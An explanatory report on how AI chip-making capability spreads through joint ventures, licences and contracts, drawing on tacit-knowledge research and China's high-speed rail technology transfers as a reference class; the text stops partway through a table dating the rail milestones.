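# Forecasting how fast AI hardware capability spreads through industrial partnerships

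## What does it mean for AI hardware capability to spread through a partnership?

AI hardware capability is the ability to make and design AI chips, and the key inputs to them, in volume. Firms in the United States, Taiwan, South Korea, Japan, the Netherlands and Germany hold most of it today. It can spread when one of these firms enters an industrial partnership, meaning a joint venture, technology licence, co-development deal or production contract that exposes its know-how to another company. The firm that shares may earn a fee, gain a factory or get access to a market, but its partner may learn enough to compete with it. The diffusion lag is the time from the start of the transfer until the partner's learning reaches a stated point.

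Chinese companies have received technology through such partnerships since the 1980s, in industries from cars to high-speed trains, so there is a record of how long they took to learn it. How far that record applies to AI chips depends first on what there is to learn.

### What goes into an AI chip

An AI chip is an integrated circuit specialised for training or running AI models. The chip is mounted on a board with its memory to make an accelerator, the device that goes into data-centre servers. The dominant supplier is Nvidia, an American company that designs chips and has other companies manufacture them.

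Making a chip starts with design. Engineers set the chip's requirements, work out the structure of its logic, and use electronic design automation (EDA) software to turn that structure into a blueprint of the physical circuit (Grunewald and Phenicie, 2023, *Introduction to AI chip making in China*). Three suppliers, Cadence, Synopsys and Siemens EDA, dominate the EDA market. A leading-edge design takes a year or longer and greatly affects performance. Nvidia has credited smaller transistors with a 2.5-fold gain over a decade and changes in chip architecture with a 400-fold gain, though much of the 400-fold gain comes from calculating with less precise numbers. At constant precision, a rough estimate cited by Grunewald and Phenicie for recent Nvidia chips puts the two gains at 4.9-fold and 7.2-fold.

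A fabrication plant, or fab, then makes the chip. The leading contract manufacturer is Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC), and its main Chinese counterpart is Semiconductor Manufacturing International Corporation (SMIC). The fab gives the designer a process design kit with the information needed to design for one of its production processes, and the designer sends back files that describe the chip's layout. Machines in the fab deposit a layer of material on a silicon disc (a wafer), print a pattern, etch part of the layer away and repeat the cycle, for hundreds of steps in all. The industry names each generation of this process in nanometres, such as 7 nm or 3 nm, though the names no longer match any dimension on the chip.

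A fab's profits depend heavily on yield, the share of chips on a wafer that work. Yields can differ widely even between two of the most experienced manufacturers in the world. Samsung's 3 nm process had a reported initial yield of 10 to 20 percent in 2022, while TSMC's, which entered mass production a few months later, had a reported yield of 60 to 80 percent. The comparison is rough because Samsung had moved to a new kind of transistor and TSMC had not.

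The printing step depends on photolithography machines, which shine ultraviolet light through a patterned plate onto a light-sensitive coating. The most advanced use extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, and only the Dutch company ASML sells them. ASML and its partners spent billions of dollars and about three decades developing the technology. Export controls have kept these machines out of China, where fabs rely on older machines that use deep ultraviolet light. Chinese developers have reportedly built partial EUV prototypes, but these are most likely far from reliable or fully functional, according to CEIAS's think-tank survey *Where China's AI chip supply chain stands in 2026* (2026).

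A fast logic chip is of little use if data reaches it slowly. Accelerators therefore carry high-bandwidth memory (HBM), made of stacked memory chips placed right beside the logic chip. The main suppliers are SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States. ChinaTalk's *How Far Can Chinese HBM Go?* divides HBM into the memory chips, a base chip that routes signals in and out of the stack, and the packaging that binds the stack together. CXMT, China's largest memory maker, faces a different bottleneck in each part.

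Advanced packaging joins the logic and memory on an interposer, usually a piece of silicon with very dense wiring. Nvidia's Blackwell, for example, combines two large logic chips with eight stacks of HBM. In 2025, memory and packaging were tighter limits than lithography. The research organisation Epoch AI estimates that the four largest AI chip designers used over 90 percent of the world's supply of HBM and CoWoS, TSMC's packaging method, but only about 12 percent of the world's advanced logic production.

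The software that lets programmers use the chip comes last. Nvidia has refined its platform, CUDA, for years. Huawei, the electronics group that leads Chinese AI chip design with its Ascend line, has a newer alternative called CANN. Epoch AI reports that when the Chinese developer DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Ascend chips, Huawei sent engineers to help, but they could not complete a training run and DeepSeek went back to Nvidia.

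### Having chips and knowing how to make them

A country can have a lot of AI computing power but little ability to produce it. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimates China's total at about 2.8 million H100-equivalents, with a 90 percent range of 1.8 to 4.8 million. One H100-equivalent is the peak arithmetic speed of one Nvidia H100, a 2022 chip.

| Source of computing power | H100-equivalents (median estimate) |
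|---|---|
| Foreign chips bought legally | 460,000 |
| Foreign chips smuggled in | 452,000 |
| Chips abroad, used remotely | 1,026,000 |
| Chips from Chinese companies | 904,000 |

Only the last row is evidence of AI hardware capability, and it overstates that capability. More than half of it is one product, Huawei's Ascend 910C. A teardown that Epoch AI cites found logic from TSMC and memory from Samsung and SK Hynix in the chip.

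The other three rows depend on supplies that governments can try to interrupt. Since 19 November 2026, a US rule has required a licence to supply advanced chips to data centres that provide significant computing power to companies headquartered in China, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a client alert from the law firm Morrison Foerster. Governments can also investigate smuggling. Tang (2026) reports in *AI chip export restrictions target China's access to U.S. technology* that Megaspeed International, a Singapore-based company, is suspected of diverting Nvidia chips to China. Skill is much harder to take back, because an engineer who has learned to raise a fab's yield still knows how after the contract ends. The spread of capability therefore needs a forecast separate from any count of chips.

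The United States and its allies restrict sales to China of high-bandwidth memory, the most advanced AI chips, and the equipment and software for making both, as MERICS's *China’s drive toward self-reliance in artificial intelligence* describes. Forecasters care about the lag because much of China's computing power in the coming years is likely to come from domestic chips, so how long the restrictions can matter depends largely on how fast Chinese firms learn to make good chips.

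### What each kind of partnership exposes

Partnerships differ in what they give the recipient access to. A licence may provide a complete set of drawings but no contact with the people who drew them, while a service contract can provide that contact without the drawings.

| Form | What the recipient typically sees | What typically stays out of sight |
|---|---|---|
| Joint venture (two or more firms own a company together) | Machines in use, factory routines, managers and engineers, the supplier network | Core design work, if the foreign parent keeps it at home |
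| Technology licence | Drawings and specifications; sometimes process recipes | The reasons for design choices, and the attempts that failed |
| Co-development | The partner's engineers at work, test results, design reasoning | Whatever each side develops alone |
| Contract manufacturing, where the recipient is the maker | Drawings, quality standards, approved suppliers; sometimes the customer's machines | How to design the next product |
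| Contract manufacturing, where the recipient is the customer | Design rules for the process, test results on finished chips | The recipes and daily practice of the factory |
| Training and service contracts | The supplier's staff, correct operation, common faults and their repair | How to design or build the machine |

The chip industry uses nearly all of these. The British firm Arm licenses ready-made circuit blocks that other companies build into their chips. Google develops its own AI chips with the American firm Broadcom. Lithography machines need extensive support to set up and service, so selling one usually means sending engineers to the buyer's plant. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* lists training for Chinese staff among the issues around the controls, alongside more obvious items such as tools and materials.

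Contract manufacturing takes up two rows because what a company learns depends on whether it designs the chips or makes them. MERICS notes that Huawei designed an AI chip for phones in 2017 and one for servers in 2018, and that TSMC made both. Huawei gained practice in designing for a leading manufacturing process, but no Chinese company gained practice in running one. A Chinese factory that made chips to a foreign firm's design would have gained practice in manufacturing but not in design.

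Refusals to cooperate can also limit how far capability spreads. Toolmakers improve their machines by working with the fabs that use them, and Grunewald and Phenicie report that Intel, Samsung and TSMC largely do not work with Chinese toolmakers. A Chinese firm can still take a foreign machine apart and copy its parts, but it won't have the experience the original maker gained from years of complaints and fixes.

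Access to people matters so much because much know-how is tacit, meaning that engineers have it but have never written it down. How much of this know-how a recipient picks up depends on its absorptive capacity, which is its ability to take in and use outside knowledge. That ability comes mostly from the recipient's own earlier research and experience.

### Three milestones

Suppose a well-known bicycle maker licenses a workshop abroad to build one of its models. A year later, the workshop is building that model from the owner's drawings. In the sixth year, it sells a bicycle that its own staff designed, perhaps with imported gears. In the fifteenth, cyclists who could buy any bicycle in the world rate the workshop's best as highly as anyone's. The know-how took one, six or fifteen years to spread, depending on which of these milestones we measure.

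The first milestone is licensed production, when the recipient makes the partner's design locally. The second is own design, when a domestic firm sells a working product it designed itself. The third is parity, when domestic products match the world's best in quality or performance. People who argue about whether a partnership "gave away" a technology are often talking about different milestones. Licensed production can come quickly because the partner helps, usually under a contract that requires it to. By the time the recipient reaches parity, the partner has strong reasons to stop helping.

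For chips, we also need to specify which step of production a date refers to. Grunewald and Phenicie judge that Huawei's Ascend 910, announced in 2019, was competitive with Nvidia's A100 in some respects, so Chinese firms reached the milestone of designing their own chips early. But the 910 was made in a foreign fab, and fabrication is most of the capability needed to produce chips. SMIC reached volume production with a 7 nm process in 2023, five years after TSMC.

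Parity is harder to date because the best product keeps improving. One can measure the gap by the age of the foreign product that the domestic one now matches, or by how far the domestic product falls short of today's best. When the leader is improving quickly, the lag in years can hold steady while the performance gap widens. Epoch AI expects Huawei's chips to stay three to four years behind Nvidia's until at least 2030, but during that period the shortfall in raw arithmetic speed grows from roughly 7-fold in 2026 to about 17.5-fold in 2027.

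The measure should also include volume, since a few good samples can't supply a data centre. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will produce 1.5 million AI chips in 2026, compared with Nvidia's 5.9 million. Huawei's chips are also weaker, so its total is about 880,000 H100-equivalents to Nvidia's 23 million, or less than 4 percent. Many of Huawei's chips still contain foreign memory that was stockpiled or smuggled. With only Chinese-made HBM, Huawei's output could stay around 1 percent of Nvidia's through 2028.

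### Why look at trains, cars and telephone switches

A student who wants to know how long a doctorate will take will usually get a better answer by asking how long the last twenty students in the department took than by adding up the time planned for each chapter. Those students' totals include delays from illness, failed experiments and absent supervisors, which plans leave out. The twenty students are a reference class, which is a set of past cases similar enough to the new one that their outcomes can serve as its starting forecast. The forecaster starts with the typical outcome and the spread around it, then adjusts for how the new case differs.

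High-speed trains, cars and telephone switches are reasonable candidates for such a class. In all three industries, foreign companies shared technology with Chinese partners in return for access to Chinese customers, under a policy known as "market for technology" (economists also call it quid pro quo). The products were complicated and drew on many suppliers. The deals are also old enough that their results are visible, which is not yet true of AI chips.

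Chips differ greatly from trains and cars, in ways that could make parity slower or faster to reach. Foreign governments did not control train or car technology the way they now control advanced chips, and a leading AI chip is out of date within a few years, while a good train design stays useful for decades. Both differences suggest that parity will take longer in chips. However, today's Chinese chip firms start with experienced designers and heavy state backing, which could speed them up. MERICS counts three phases of the national chip fund, worth 139 billion, 204 billion and 340 billion yuan, though with mixed results so far. Historians and worried legislators also tend to pay more attention to partnerships that produced a world-class rival than to those that taught the Chinese partner very little, so a reference class drawn from famous examples will probably make learning look faster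 than it usually is.

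## Why do blueprints alone not transfer a capability?

A company can buy a complete set of drawings and still fail to make the product. One reason is tacit knowledge, the know-how that never got into the drawings. The other is absorptive capacity, the buyer's ability to use what it receives. Together they explain most of why some companies learn from a partner in five years and others hardly learn at all.

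### Know-how that nobody wrote down

The chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi introduced the idea of tacit knowledge, which he summarized in *The Tacit Dimension* (1966) as "we can know more than we can tell". For example, most people can pick a friend's face out of a crowd but can't list the features they recognize it by.

Physics Today's *Learning to build the bomb* quotes a later definition of tacit knowledge, by the sociologists Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi, that covers knowledge people have not put into words and perhaps cannot. The difference matters to a forecaster because if an engineer never wrote something down, somebody can write it down later and the next recipient will learn faster, but if nobody can put it into words, each new recipient has to learn it by practice.

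The classic evidence comes from *The TEA Set* (Collins, 1974), which followed British laboratories as they tried to copy the TEA laser, a gas laser that works at ordinary air pressure. A Canadian defence laboratory first ran one in 1968 but kept it secret until 1970. The device was small and cost £500 to £2,000, and anyone who had already built the simpler version could build another in a few days. It also made a good test because it was easy to tell whether a laser worked.

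Collins interviewed scientists at seven British laboratories and at the five North American ones involved in passing on the technique for building TEA lasers. Nobody he spoke to had built a working laser from written sources alone, though several had tried, with sources that included unpublished internal reports. The laboratories that succeeded had visited a working laser, telephoned its builders or exchanged staff with them. Four of the twelve transfers he traced involved a person moving for a long period. Scientists twice tried to learn from someone who had all the details but had never built the laser, and failed both times.

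In a later Physics Today *Q&A*, Collins described one thing the articles left out. The laser needed a big, heavy capacitor connected to its top electrode. The circuit diagram was correct, but circuit diagrams don't show how long a wire should be, so people working from it naturally put the capacitor on the bench and ran a long wire up to the electrode. The long wire had too much inductance (it resisted sudden changes in current), so the laser did not work. People who had visited another laboratory had seen the metal frame that held the capacitor close to the electrode, and they built one too.

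The experts often did not know which details mattered either. One told Collins that he had four conflicting theories of how the laser worked. Another group passed on equations for the shape of the electrodes and gave the impression that the shape had to be very exact. One laboratory found the machining impossible. Another British laboratory built a working laser with electrodes filed roughly to shape by hand, and an American one built a working laser with lengths of aluminium banister rail. Collins estimates that cooperation could have saved about six months and £2,000 in this case.

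Some scientists also withheld information on purpose. They accepted visitors and answered their questions but volunteered nothing, so visitors who didn't know what to ask learned little. The most helpful British laboratory was also the most advanced, and Collins thinks it shared freely because it had the least to fear from the others. Industrial partners may likewise teach willingly until the recipient starts to look like a rival.

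Collins admits that a new, experimental technique was probably an unusually good place to find tacit knowledge. A later article improved the written record with scale drawings and part numbers, although the first American group to follow it still began by phoning its authors. A company that pays for a licence can demand far better documents than a physicist gets from a journal, so the laser study probably understates how much a good technical package can transfer. Even so, the Canadian laboratory gave the firms that licensed its laser continuing advice as well as engineers' drawings.

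### Can a country forget how to build something?

MacKenzie and Spinardi applied the idea to a much larger project, building nuclear weapons, in *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* (1995), using the history of nuclear programmes and interviews with weapons designers. In an article for The Independent, they write that physicists on the Manhattan Project expected the hard part to be producing plutonium and enriched uranium. Eugene Wigner advised Edward Teller against joining Los Alamos because he thought the work there would hardly be a challenge. The laboratory grew to several thousand people, and much of their work was engineering that the physicists had not expected to be so hard.

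Scientists in later programmes knew that a bomb was possible, and some knew much more. The Soviet Union had a detailed description of the American plutonium bomb from the spy Klaus Fuchs, but did not test its copy until 1949, four years after the first American test. Britain, which had sent scientists to Los Alamos, tested its first bomb in 1952. We can't tell from these dates how much of the delay came from missing know-how, because both countries also had to produce the plutonium. In *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD*, Dennis lists many other requirements, including computing power, processing plants and institutions that can run a large construction project.

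There is also evidence that design depends less on personal contact than MacKenzie and Spinardi suggest. In the 1960s the Livermore laboratory in California asked a few young physicists with no weapons experience to design a bomb from public information. They produced a credible design in about three years. But they did not have to build it, and much of the Manhattan Project's know-how concerned building.

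MacKenzie and Spinardi argue that know-how can disappear. If designers stop working and train no successors, a country that wanted nuclear weapons again would have to reinvent much of what it once knew, even with the documents in its archives. A later episode supports this argument. American plants made a classified warhead material, known as Fogbank, until the late 1980s. When the government wanted more, few records of the process survived and almost all the experienced staff had gone, the Government Accountability Office reported in 2009. The engineers who revived production eventually found that their cleaner modern process removed an impurity that the material had depended on without the original makers knowing it.

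A company retains a skill only if its engineers keep practising it and teach it to others. A recipient that stops production after the foreign staff leave can lose what it learned. A forecast therefore depends partly on whether the recipient has enough orders to keep its factory running.

### The same lesson teaches some firms more than others

In *Absorptive Capacity*, Cohen and Levinthal (1990) include the ability to recognise valuable outside information in their definition of the term. To show how much earlier knowledge helps, they cite a study in which students who already knew the programming language Pascal learned another, LISP, much more effectively than beginners, partly because they already understood many of the concepts.

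A firm also needs people who can pass knowledge to one another. An engineer who understands the foreign partner is of limited use if nobody in the factory can follow her explanations. For the same reason, a firm can't quickly gain absorptive capacity by hiring experts. Newcomers need time to learn how the company works, and Cohen and Levinthal cite research that found considerable delays before new technical staff fitted in.

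In 1989 they had put the idea into an equation:

z = M + γ(θ·ΣM_other + T)

- z is the technical knowledge the firm gains.
- M is its own research.
- ΣM_other is the research of all the other firms in the industry, added together.
- θ (theta) is the share of that research that spills over, from 0 (complete secrecy) to 1 (complete openness).
- T is useful knowledge from outside the industry, for example from universities and government laboratories.
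- γ (gamma) is the firm's absorptive capacity, meaning the share of all this outside knowledge that it can use, from 0 to 1.

The firm's own research enters the equation twice, directly as M and indirectly through γ, which rises with M. Suppose a firm does 10 units of research, its rivals do 100, half of the rivals' research spills over, and universities add 30. The outside pool is then 0.5 × 100 + 30 = 80. If the firm can use a fifth of it, it gains 10 + 0.2 × 80 = 26. If the firm doubles its research to 20, and we suppose this raises γ from 0.2 to 0.35, it gains 20 + 0.35 × 80 = 48. Of the extra 22 units, 10 come from the firm's own research and 12 from outside research that was already available but that the firm couldn't use before.

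The next table adds a partnership. To keep it simple, the partnership makes all of the rivals' research visible, so θ rises from 0.5 to 1 and the pool from 80 to 130. All the numbers are invented.

| Situation | M | γ | Outside pool | z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 10 | 0.20 | 80 | 26 |
| Research doubles, γ does not change | 20 | 0.20 | 80 | 36 |
| Research doubles and γ rises | 20 | 0.35 | 80 | 48 |
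| Partnership, original research | 10 | 0.20 | 130 | 36 |
| Partnership, doubled research | 20 | 0.35 | 130 | 65.5 |

The partnership is worth 10 units to the firm with little research and 17.5 to the firm with more. Two companies with the same contract and drawings can therefore learn at different speeds.

The equation can indicate which factors speed or slow the spread of a capability, but it isn't suitable for calculating a date. Leahy and Neary (2007), in *Absorptive capacity, R&D spillovers, and public policy*, point out that γ depends on the firm's own research but not on how much research its rivals do. This implies that a tiny laboratory would absorb the same share of a giant's output as of a small competitor's, which is hard to believe. They also object to the assumption that a firm's own research always adds more to γ when outside knowledge is harder to learn. The assumption seems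 right up to a point, but if a technology is nearly impossible to absorb, a little more research won't help. The equation also treats knowledge as a quantity that one can add up, so it can't capture a case like that of the laser builders, who had nearly everything they needed but didn't know how long one wire had to be.

Cohen and Levinthal tested the idea on 1,719 business units of 318 American manufacturers, using research spending from 1975 to 1977 and a survey of research managers. If firms do research partly to learn, they should spend more on it where outside knowledge is valuable but hard to use. The results mostly fit this prediction. Research spending rose more with the importance of basic science, which takes more work to apply, than with the importance of applied science. In chemicals and electrical equipment, firms spent more on research where more of it leaked to rivals, contrary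 to the older view that leaks only discourage research, though one of the statistical methods gave a weaker result.

This evidence is indirect because it measures what firms spent, not what they learned. *R&D/Returns Causality*, a paper in Management Science, raises another problem. Studies often find that firms that do more research benefit more from their rivals' research, and they credit absorptive capacity. But a firm that does half of an industry's research may have little to learn from rivals that each do 5 percent. Perhaps some firms are better at research, so they do more of it and get more out of it. If so, a weak firm that raises its research budget will learn less than the equation suggests.

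### Falling behind and catching up

Each piece of knowledge makes the next easier to learn, so a firm that stops investing in a fast-moving field may never get back in. Cohen and Levinthal call this lockout. The firm finds new work harder to understand and becomes worse at noticing which new work matters. They quote the economic policy writer Robert Reich, who worried about the American company Monsanto leaving one kind of silicon manufacturing: "once off the technological escalator it's difficult to get back on."

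Other economists have stressed that a follower has more to copy when it is further behind. Aghion and Jaravel, in *Knowledge Spillovers, Innovation and Growth*, combine both effects in a model of whole economies. Let a be the follower's productivity as a share of the leader's. For a given effort at imitation, the follower's growth from copying is proportional to 1/a − 1, which is 3 when the follower is a quarter as productive as the leader, 1 when it is half as productive, and about 0.11 when it is nine tenths as productive. A follower that is close behind therefore has to rely on its own innovation. The gap can still grow if a follower that is far behind lacks the skilled people to copy the leader.

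If firms behave similarly, the time a company takes to reach licensed production is a poor predictor of how long it will take to reach parity, because copying helps a lot early on but very little near the end.

### The choice of partner and the race to learn

Peter Lane and Michael Lubatkin argue in *Relative Absorptive Capacity and Interorganizational Learning* (1998) that a firm may learn quickly from one partner and slowly from another. A review by van den Bosch, van Wijk and Volberda, *Absorptive Capacity* (2003), treats this argument as an extension of Cohen and Levinthal's work from single firms to pairs. Lane and Lubatkin call one firm the student and the other the teacher, and argue that the student learns more if the two share basic knowledge, organise and pay their people in similar ways, and see similar problems as worth solving. They tested this on research alliances between pharmaceutical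 and biotechnology companies, and their measures of similarity explained learning better than the student's research spending did. Drug research differs greatly from factory work, but the result is a reason not to give each company a single score for absorptive capacity.

The partner supplying the technology usually wants to learn something too. In *Competition for Competence and Inter-Partner Learning Within International Strategic Alliances* (1991), Gary Hamel studied nine international alliances and described them as races to learn. The partner that learns faster soon needs the other less, and can demand better terms or leave. Hamel found that how much a firm learned depended on whether it set out to learn, how open its partner was, and how well its own staff could absorb what they saw. A joint venture may therefore break up early because one side has learned what it wanted, or last for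 decades without the local partner learning much.

The rate at which partners learn from each other also changes over time. In *The temporal effects of relative and firm-level absorptive capacity on interorganizational learning*, Schildt, Keil and Maula (2012) tracked learning through citations between partners' patents and found that it rose early in an alliance and later declined. Patents contain only what people wrote down, so tacit knowledge may follow a different pattern. But if the pattern holds more widely, ending a partnership in its second year would prevent much more learning than ending it in its twelfth.

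### Is copying getting harder?

In 1906 Britain launched HMS Dreadnought, a battleship that made older ones obsolete. Germany had comparable ships in service about three years later. Gilli and Gilli (2019), in *Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet*, contrast this with China's efforts to match American stealth fighters, which they judge to have fallen well short. They argue that military technology has become too complex for imitation to save much time or money. Modern communications and global trade make information easier to get, but the growth in complexity outweighs this.

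Their explanation uses both ideas above. A country now needs a much stronger scientific and industrial base to use a stolen design, and large, experienced teams hold more of the know-how. Gady's (2019) interview with the two researchers, *Andrea and Mauro Gilli on Why China Can't Steal Its Way*, concludes that industrial espionage and reverse engineering therefore give a smaller advantage than they used to. The Diplomat's *Is China's Path to Military Parity With the US Through Intellectual Property* (2019) emphasizes the industrial base, whose growing complexity could make the first mover's lead last longer.

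Horowitz and Pasandideh (2019), in *Correspondence*, responded in the same journal on how rising powers imitate military technology, and Gilli and Gilli replied there. Two doubts about the original argument matter most for a forecast. First, battleships and stealth fighters differ in much more than complexity. Imperial Germany was already one of the world's leading industrial and scientific powers, so it may have caught up quickly because of its high absorptive capacity, and a weaker country might have failed to copy the Dreadnought too. Second, a rising power does not always need a copy. It may do better with a different weapon that exploits its rival's weaknesses, in which case the time it takes to match a particular aircraft is a poor measure of the balance of power.

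Some of the argument applies only to systems integration, the work of making many different parts work together. A fighter's engine, radar, software and shape all affect one another, so a change that improves one may make another worse. Many of these problems appear only in the complete aircraft, and each test aircraft is expensive. In AI hardware, this description fits a lithography machine well and, to a lesser extent, a large cluster of accelerators with its software. A copied part is of little use in either if the rest of the system doesn't suit it.

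A factory process is complex in another way, because small failure rates compound over many steps. Suppose a product must survive 500 steps. If each step succeeds 99.9 percent of the time, independently of the others, about 61 percent of the products work. If each succeeds 99.5 percent of the time, only about 8 percent work. Real faults are not independent, but the calculation shows why a factory that seems to do everything almost right can still fail. So complexity makes factory processes hard to imitate too, and tacit knowledge matters at least as much, as Fogbank's impurity suggests.

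But a factory has a big advantage over an aircraft programme because it makes the same thing thousands of times and can measure the result. Engineers can change one step, see what happens and try again, so they can discover much of the missing know-how themselves if someone pays for the failures. They can also buy some of it built into equipment. Cohen and Levinthal expect an innovation to spread faster when it is fully built into equipment than when its users need expertise of their own. A recipient that can buy the best tools will therefore learn much faster than one that must also build them. Know-how from chip factories also spreads at different speeds, depending on how much of it is built into the equipment.

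Buyers can also tolerate a slightly worse chip more easily than a slightly worse fighter, because the chip can still train a model at a higher cost, while the fighter may be shot down by a better opponent. Gilli and Gilli's argument is therefore a much stronger reason to expect slow progress to parity, especially in toolmaking, than to expect that a country will fail to produce usable chips.

### What to look for in a recipient

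Nobody can measure γ directly, but forecasters can look for signs of it before a partnership begins.

| Sign | Suggests high capacity | Suggests low capacity | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier projects | The firm tried to build the product itself, even if it failed, and kept the team | The firm has only assembled imported kits | A failure teaches little if the team scattered |
| Engineers | Many have worked on similar products and can explain them to colleagues | A few recent hires hold all the expertise | Counts of graduates include people with no practice |
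| Suppliers | Local firms already make difficult parts to tight standards | Nearly every part comes from the partner | Local suppliers may depend on foreign tools |
| Research | Steady spending on the same technology, with its own test facilities | Spending starts with the contract or goes mainly on fees | Good firms may spend more because they are good |
| Match with the partner | Similar products, methods and technical language | Little in common beyond the contract | A close rival may share less |

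Earlier failures may be the most underrated of these. Engineers who spent ten years on a product that never sold know where they got stuck, so they arrive at the partner's factory with a list of questions. An outsider might see only the failure and conclude that their company is bad at engineering. Collins's scientists answered visitors' questions but volunteered nothing else, so they would have told such engineers a lot more than they told a beginner. Without that preparation, a recipient may learn how to carry out each step but not why, a recurring complaint in China's train contracts.

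The signs can change during a partnership. Engineers may leave for a rival, as happened between Chinese carmakers, and take their skill to a firm outside the partnership. A forecaster should also score the signs as they stood when the transfer began, because someone who knows the outcome can easily find evidence of high absorptive capacity in a company that succeeded and overlook the same evidence in one that failed.

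## How fast did China's train makers learn from their foreign partners?

China's train makers took about three years to build foreign high-speed trains in their own factories, six to sell a faster train that they called their own design, and twelve to develop one that they could more credibly call their own. These periods start in October 2004, when the Ministry of Railways signed its first big contracts with foreign companies. By then, Chinese engineers had been trying to build fast trains for more than fifteen years.

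### The trains before 2004

The trains are electric multiple units, which have motors spread along the carriages instead of a locomotive. In 1988 a factory in Changchun and two research institutes developed an early Chinese one, the KDZ1, which never entered service. In the mid-1990s the ministry leased a train from the Swedish firm ADTranz to learn from it, but dropped the idea of using more as maintenance costs rose. Several Chinese prototypes followed between 1999 and 2001, but only the Blue Arrow entered regular service, and its factory made just eight. This history comes from *Heading Off Track*, a very critical report on China's rail policy by ITIF, an American think tank.

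The most ambitious attempt was the China Star, which the ministry planned in 2001. It reached 321 km/h in trials, but its bearings overheated at top speed and it needed repairs more often than international standards allow. Less than two years later, the ministry called the core technology immature and shelved the train.

These failures could still add to China's absorptive capacity if the engineers kept working on fast trains. At least some of the organisations did keep working on them. The Changchun factory behind the KDZ1 was later one of four to receive a complete set of foreign manufacturing technology.

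Zhang Shuguang, a senior ministry engineer, said in 2007 that China might have needed more than a decade to catch up without foreign help. He was defending the ministry's policy, so his estimate may be too high.

### One buyer and four sellers

Liu Zhijun became railways minister in 2003 and decided to trade access to the Chinese market for foreign technology. On 17 June 2004 the ministry invited bids for trains that could run at 200 km/h. *Chinese High Speed Rail Leapfrog Development* (Barrett, 2014) lists the conditions, using Chinese official sources and state media. A foreign firm had to sign a technology transfer agreement with a Chinese manufacturer before it could bid. It had to hand over the key technology and later improvements, and the finished trains had to carry a Chinese brand. Foreign staff could train and advise the Chinese companies, but those companies eventually had to be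 able to manage without them.

The Chinese manufacturers belonged to two state-owned groups, CSR and CNR, which later merged to form CRRC. The ministry bought all of their high-speed trains, so a foreign firm that disliked its terms had no other Chinese railway to sell to.

Siemens won no orders in the first round after asking for 350 million yuan per train plus €390 million for the technology, and leaving as many as 50 points in the tender unanswered. Kawasaki Heavy Industries of Japan, which offered a slower train, accepted 9.3 billion yuan for 60 trains, or 155 million each. In 2005 Siemens returned with lower prices and agreed to a full technology transfer.

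The Japanese companies also disagreed among themselves about selling their technology. Hitachi and Nippon Sharyo refused, so the ministry turned to Kawasaki, which agreed despite other Japanese firms' objections.

| Foreign firm | Chinese builder | First order | Name in China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kawasaki (Japan) | Sifang, part of CSR | 60 trains, October 2004 | CRH2 |
| Alstom (France) | Changchun, part of CNR | 60 trains, October 2004 | CRH5 |
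| Bombardier (Canada) | Joint venture with Sifang | 40 trains, 2004 tender | CRH1 |
| Siemens (Germany) | Tangshan, part of CNR | 60 trains, November 2005 | CRH3 |

The sellers knew they might be training competitors, but ITIF reports that Siemens and Kawasaki executives wanted the contracts and feared their rivals would take them if they refused. The potential market was also large. When Alstom shipped its first train in December 2006, it expected China to order 1,000 trains of this kind over the next decade, compared with about 120 in Europe, according to Alstom's *From Savigliano to Changchun* (2006).

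### What the contracts taught

Alstom and Kawasaki split their orders of 60 trains each in the same way. The foreign company would deliver three complete trains and six as kits for assembly in China, and the Chinese partner would build the other 51. Local workers would therefore start by assembling foreign-made parts, then make more of the parts themselves. The ministry was impatient even with this schedule and, according to ITIF, had four of Alstom's six kit trains made in China instead.

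The best description of what the foreign companies handed over comes from Lin, Qin and Xie (2016), in *International Technology Transfer and Domestic Innovation*, who drew on ministry reports and interviews with CSR and CNR engineers. A typical contract had four parts:

- joint design, which meant adapting the foreign train to Chinese conditions
- access to the blueprints
- instructions for manufacturing
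- training for engineers.

The foreign firms withheld the principles behind the design and the data that supported them, so Chinese engineers learned how to build the train but not why it was designed that way. For example, a factory can copy an axle from a blueprint that gives its thickness, and the copy will work on the train it was meant for. But an engineer who wants to run the train 100 km/h faster needs to know how much load the axle can take before it cracks, which the blueprint doesn't show. She has to repeat the tests or work backwards from the finished part.

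The foreign companies transferred a lot of know-how. ITIF, citing a 2012 presentation by an Alstom executive, reports that Alstom trained over 500 staff, handed over more than 25,000 documents and provided hundreds of hours of expert advice a month. Local sourcing began with interior fittings, moved on to batteries, and reached traction motors, brakes and gearboxes last. Alstom also helped its 40 European suppliers of secondary parts find Chinese partners, so the learning spread well beyond the company that assembled the train. Even so, the local share of the last batch was only 65 percent, according to Fondazione Italia Cina (2011).

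Kawasaki took dozens of CSR engineers to Japan for training, and some of them later helped set up the Sifang factory in Qingdao. The training gave the engineers the personal contact through which tacit knowledge usually passes. The ministry then repeatedly sought more technology to make the trains faster, and Kawasaki earned several million dollars in fees each time.

The ministry set up its own research programme to learn why the foreign technology worked as it did. In February 2008 it signed an agreement with the science ministry to develop trains for 350 km/h and above. Barrett reports that the programme brought together 25 universities, 11 research institutes and 51 laboratories and engineering centres, with nearly 10 billion yuan from the science ministry. China therefore paid for the foreign technology and then for the research it needed to understand and change it.

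### Dating the milestones

Licensed production came quickly, after a lag of two to three years. Bombardier's joint venture delivered trains in 2006, and ITIF writes that Chinese firms were producing trains with the foreign technology within three years of the tenders.

The ministry claimed much more than this. Caixin's *Word Games for 'Local' Train Manufacturing* (2012) quotes Zhang declaring in 2007 that, after nearly three years of "digestion", Chinese companies had mastered nine key technologies and ten supporting ones. The count means little, since descriptions of Alstom's contract alone put the number of key technologies at either seven or ten. In 2007, Chinese companies could at least build the trains they had licensed.

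The start of independent Chinese design is harder to date because the trains changed step by step. CSR's president said the company developed 350 km/h trains independently and began producing them in December 2007. In 2008 CSR ended its cooperation with Kawasaki and kept building new versions of the CRH2 alone. The CRH380A, which entered service in 2010, was the first train that Sifang's engineers presented as entirely their own. The Fuxing, which CRRC built to a new Chinese standard, debuted in 2016.

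| Milestone | Event | Date | Lag from October 2004 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Licensed production | Chinese factories build the foreign designs | 2006 to 2007 | 2 to 3 years |
| Own design, weak claim | CSR starts producing a 350 km/h train | December 2007 | 3 years |
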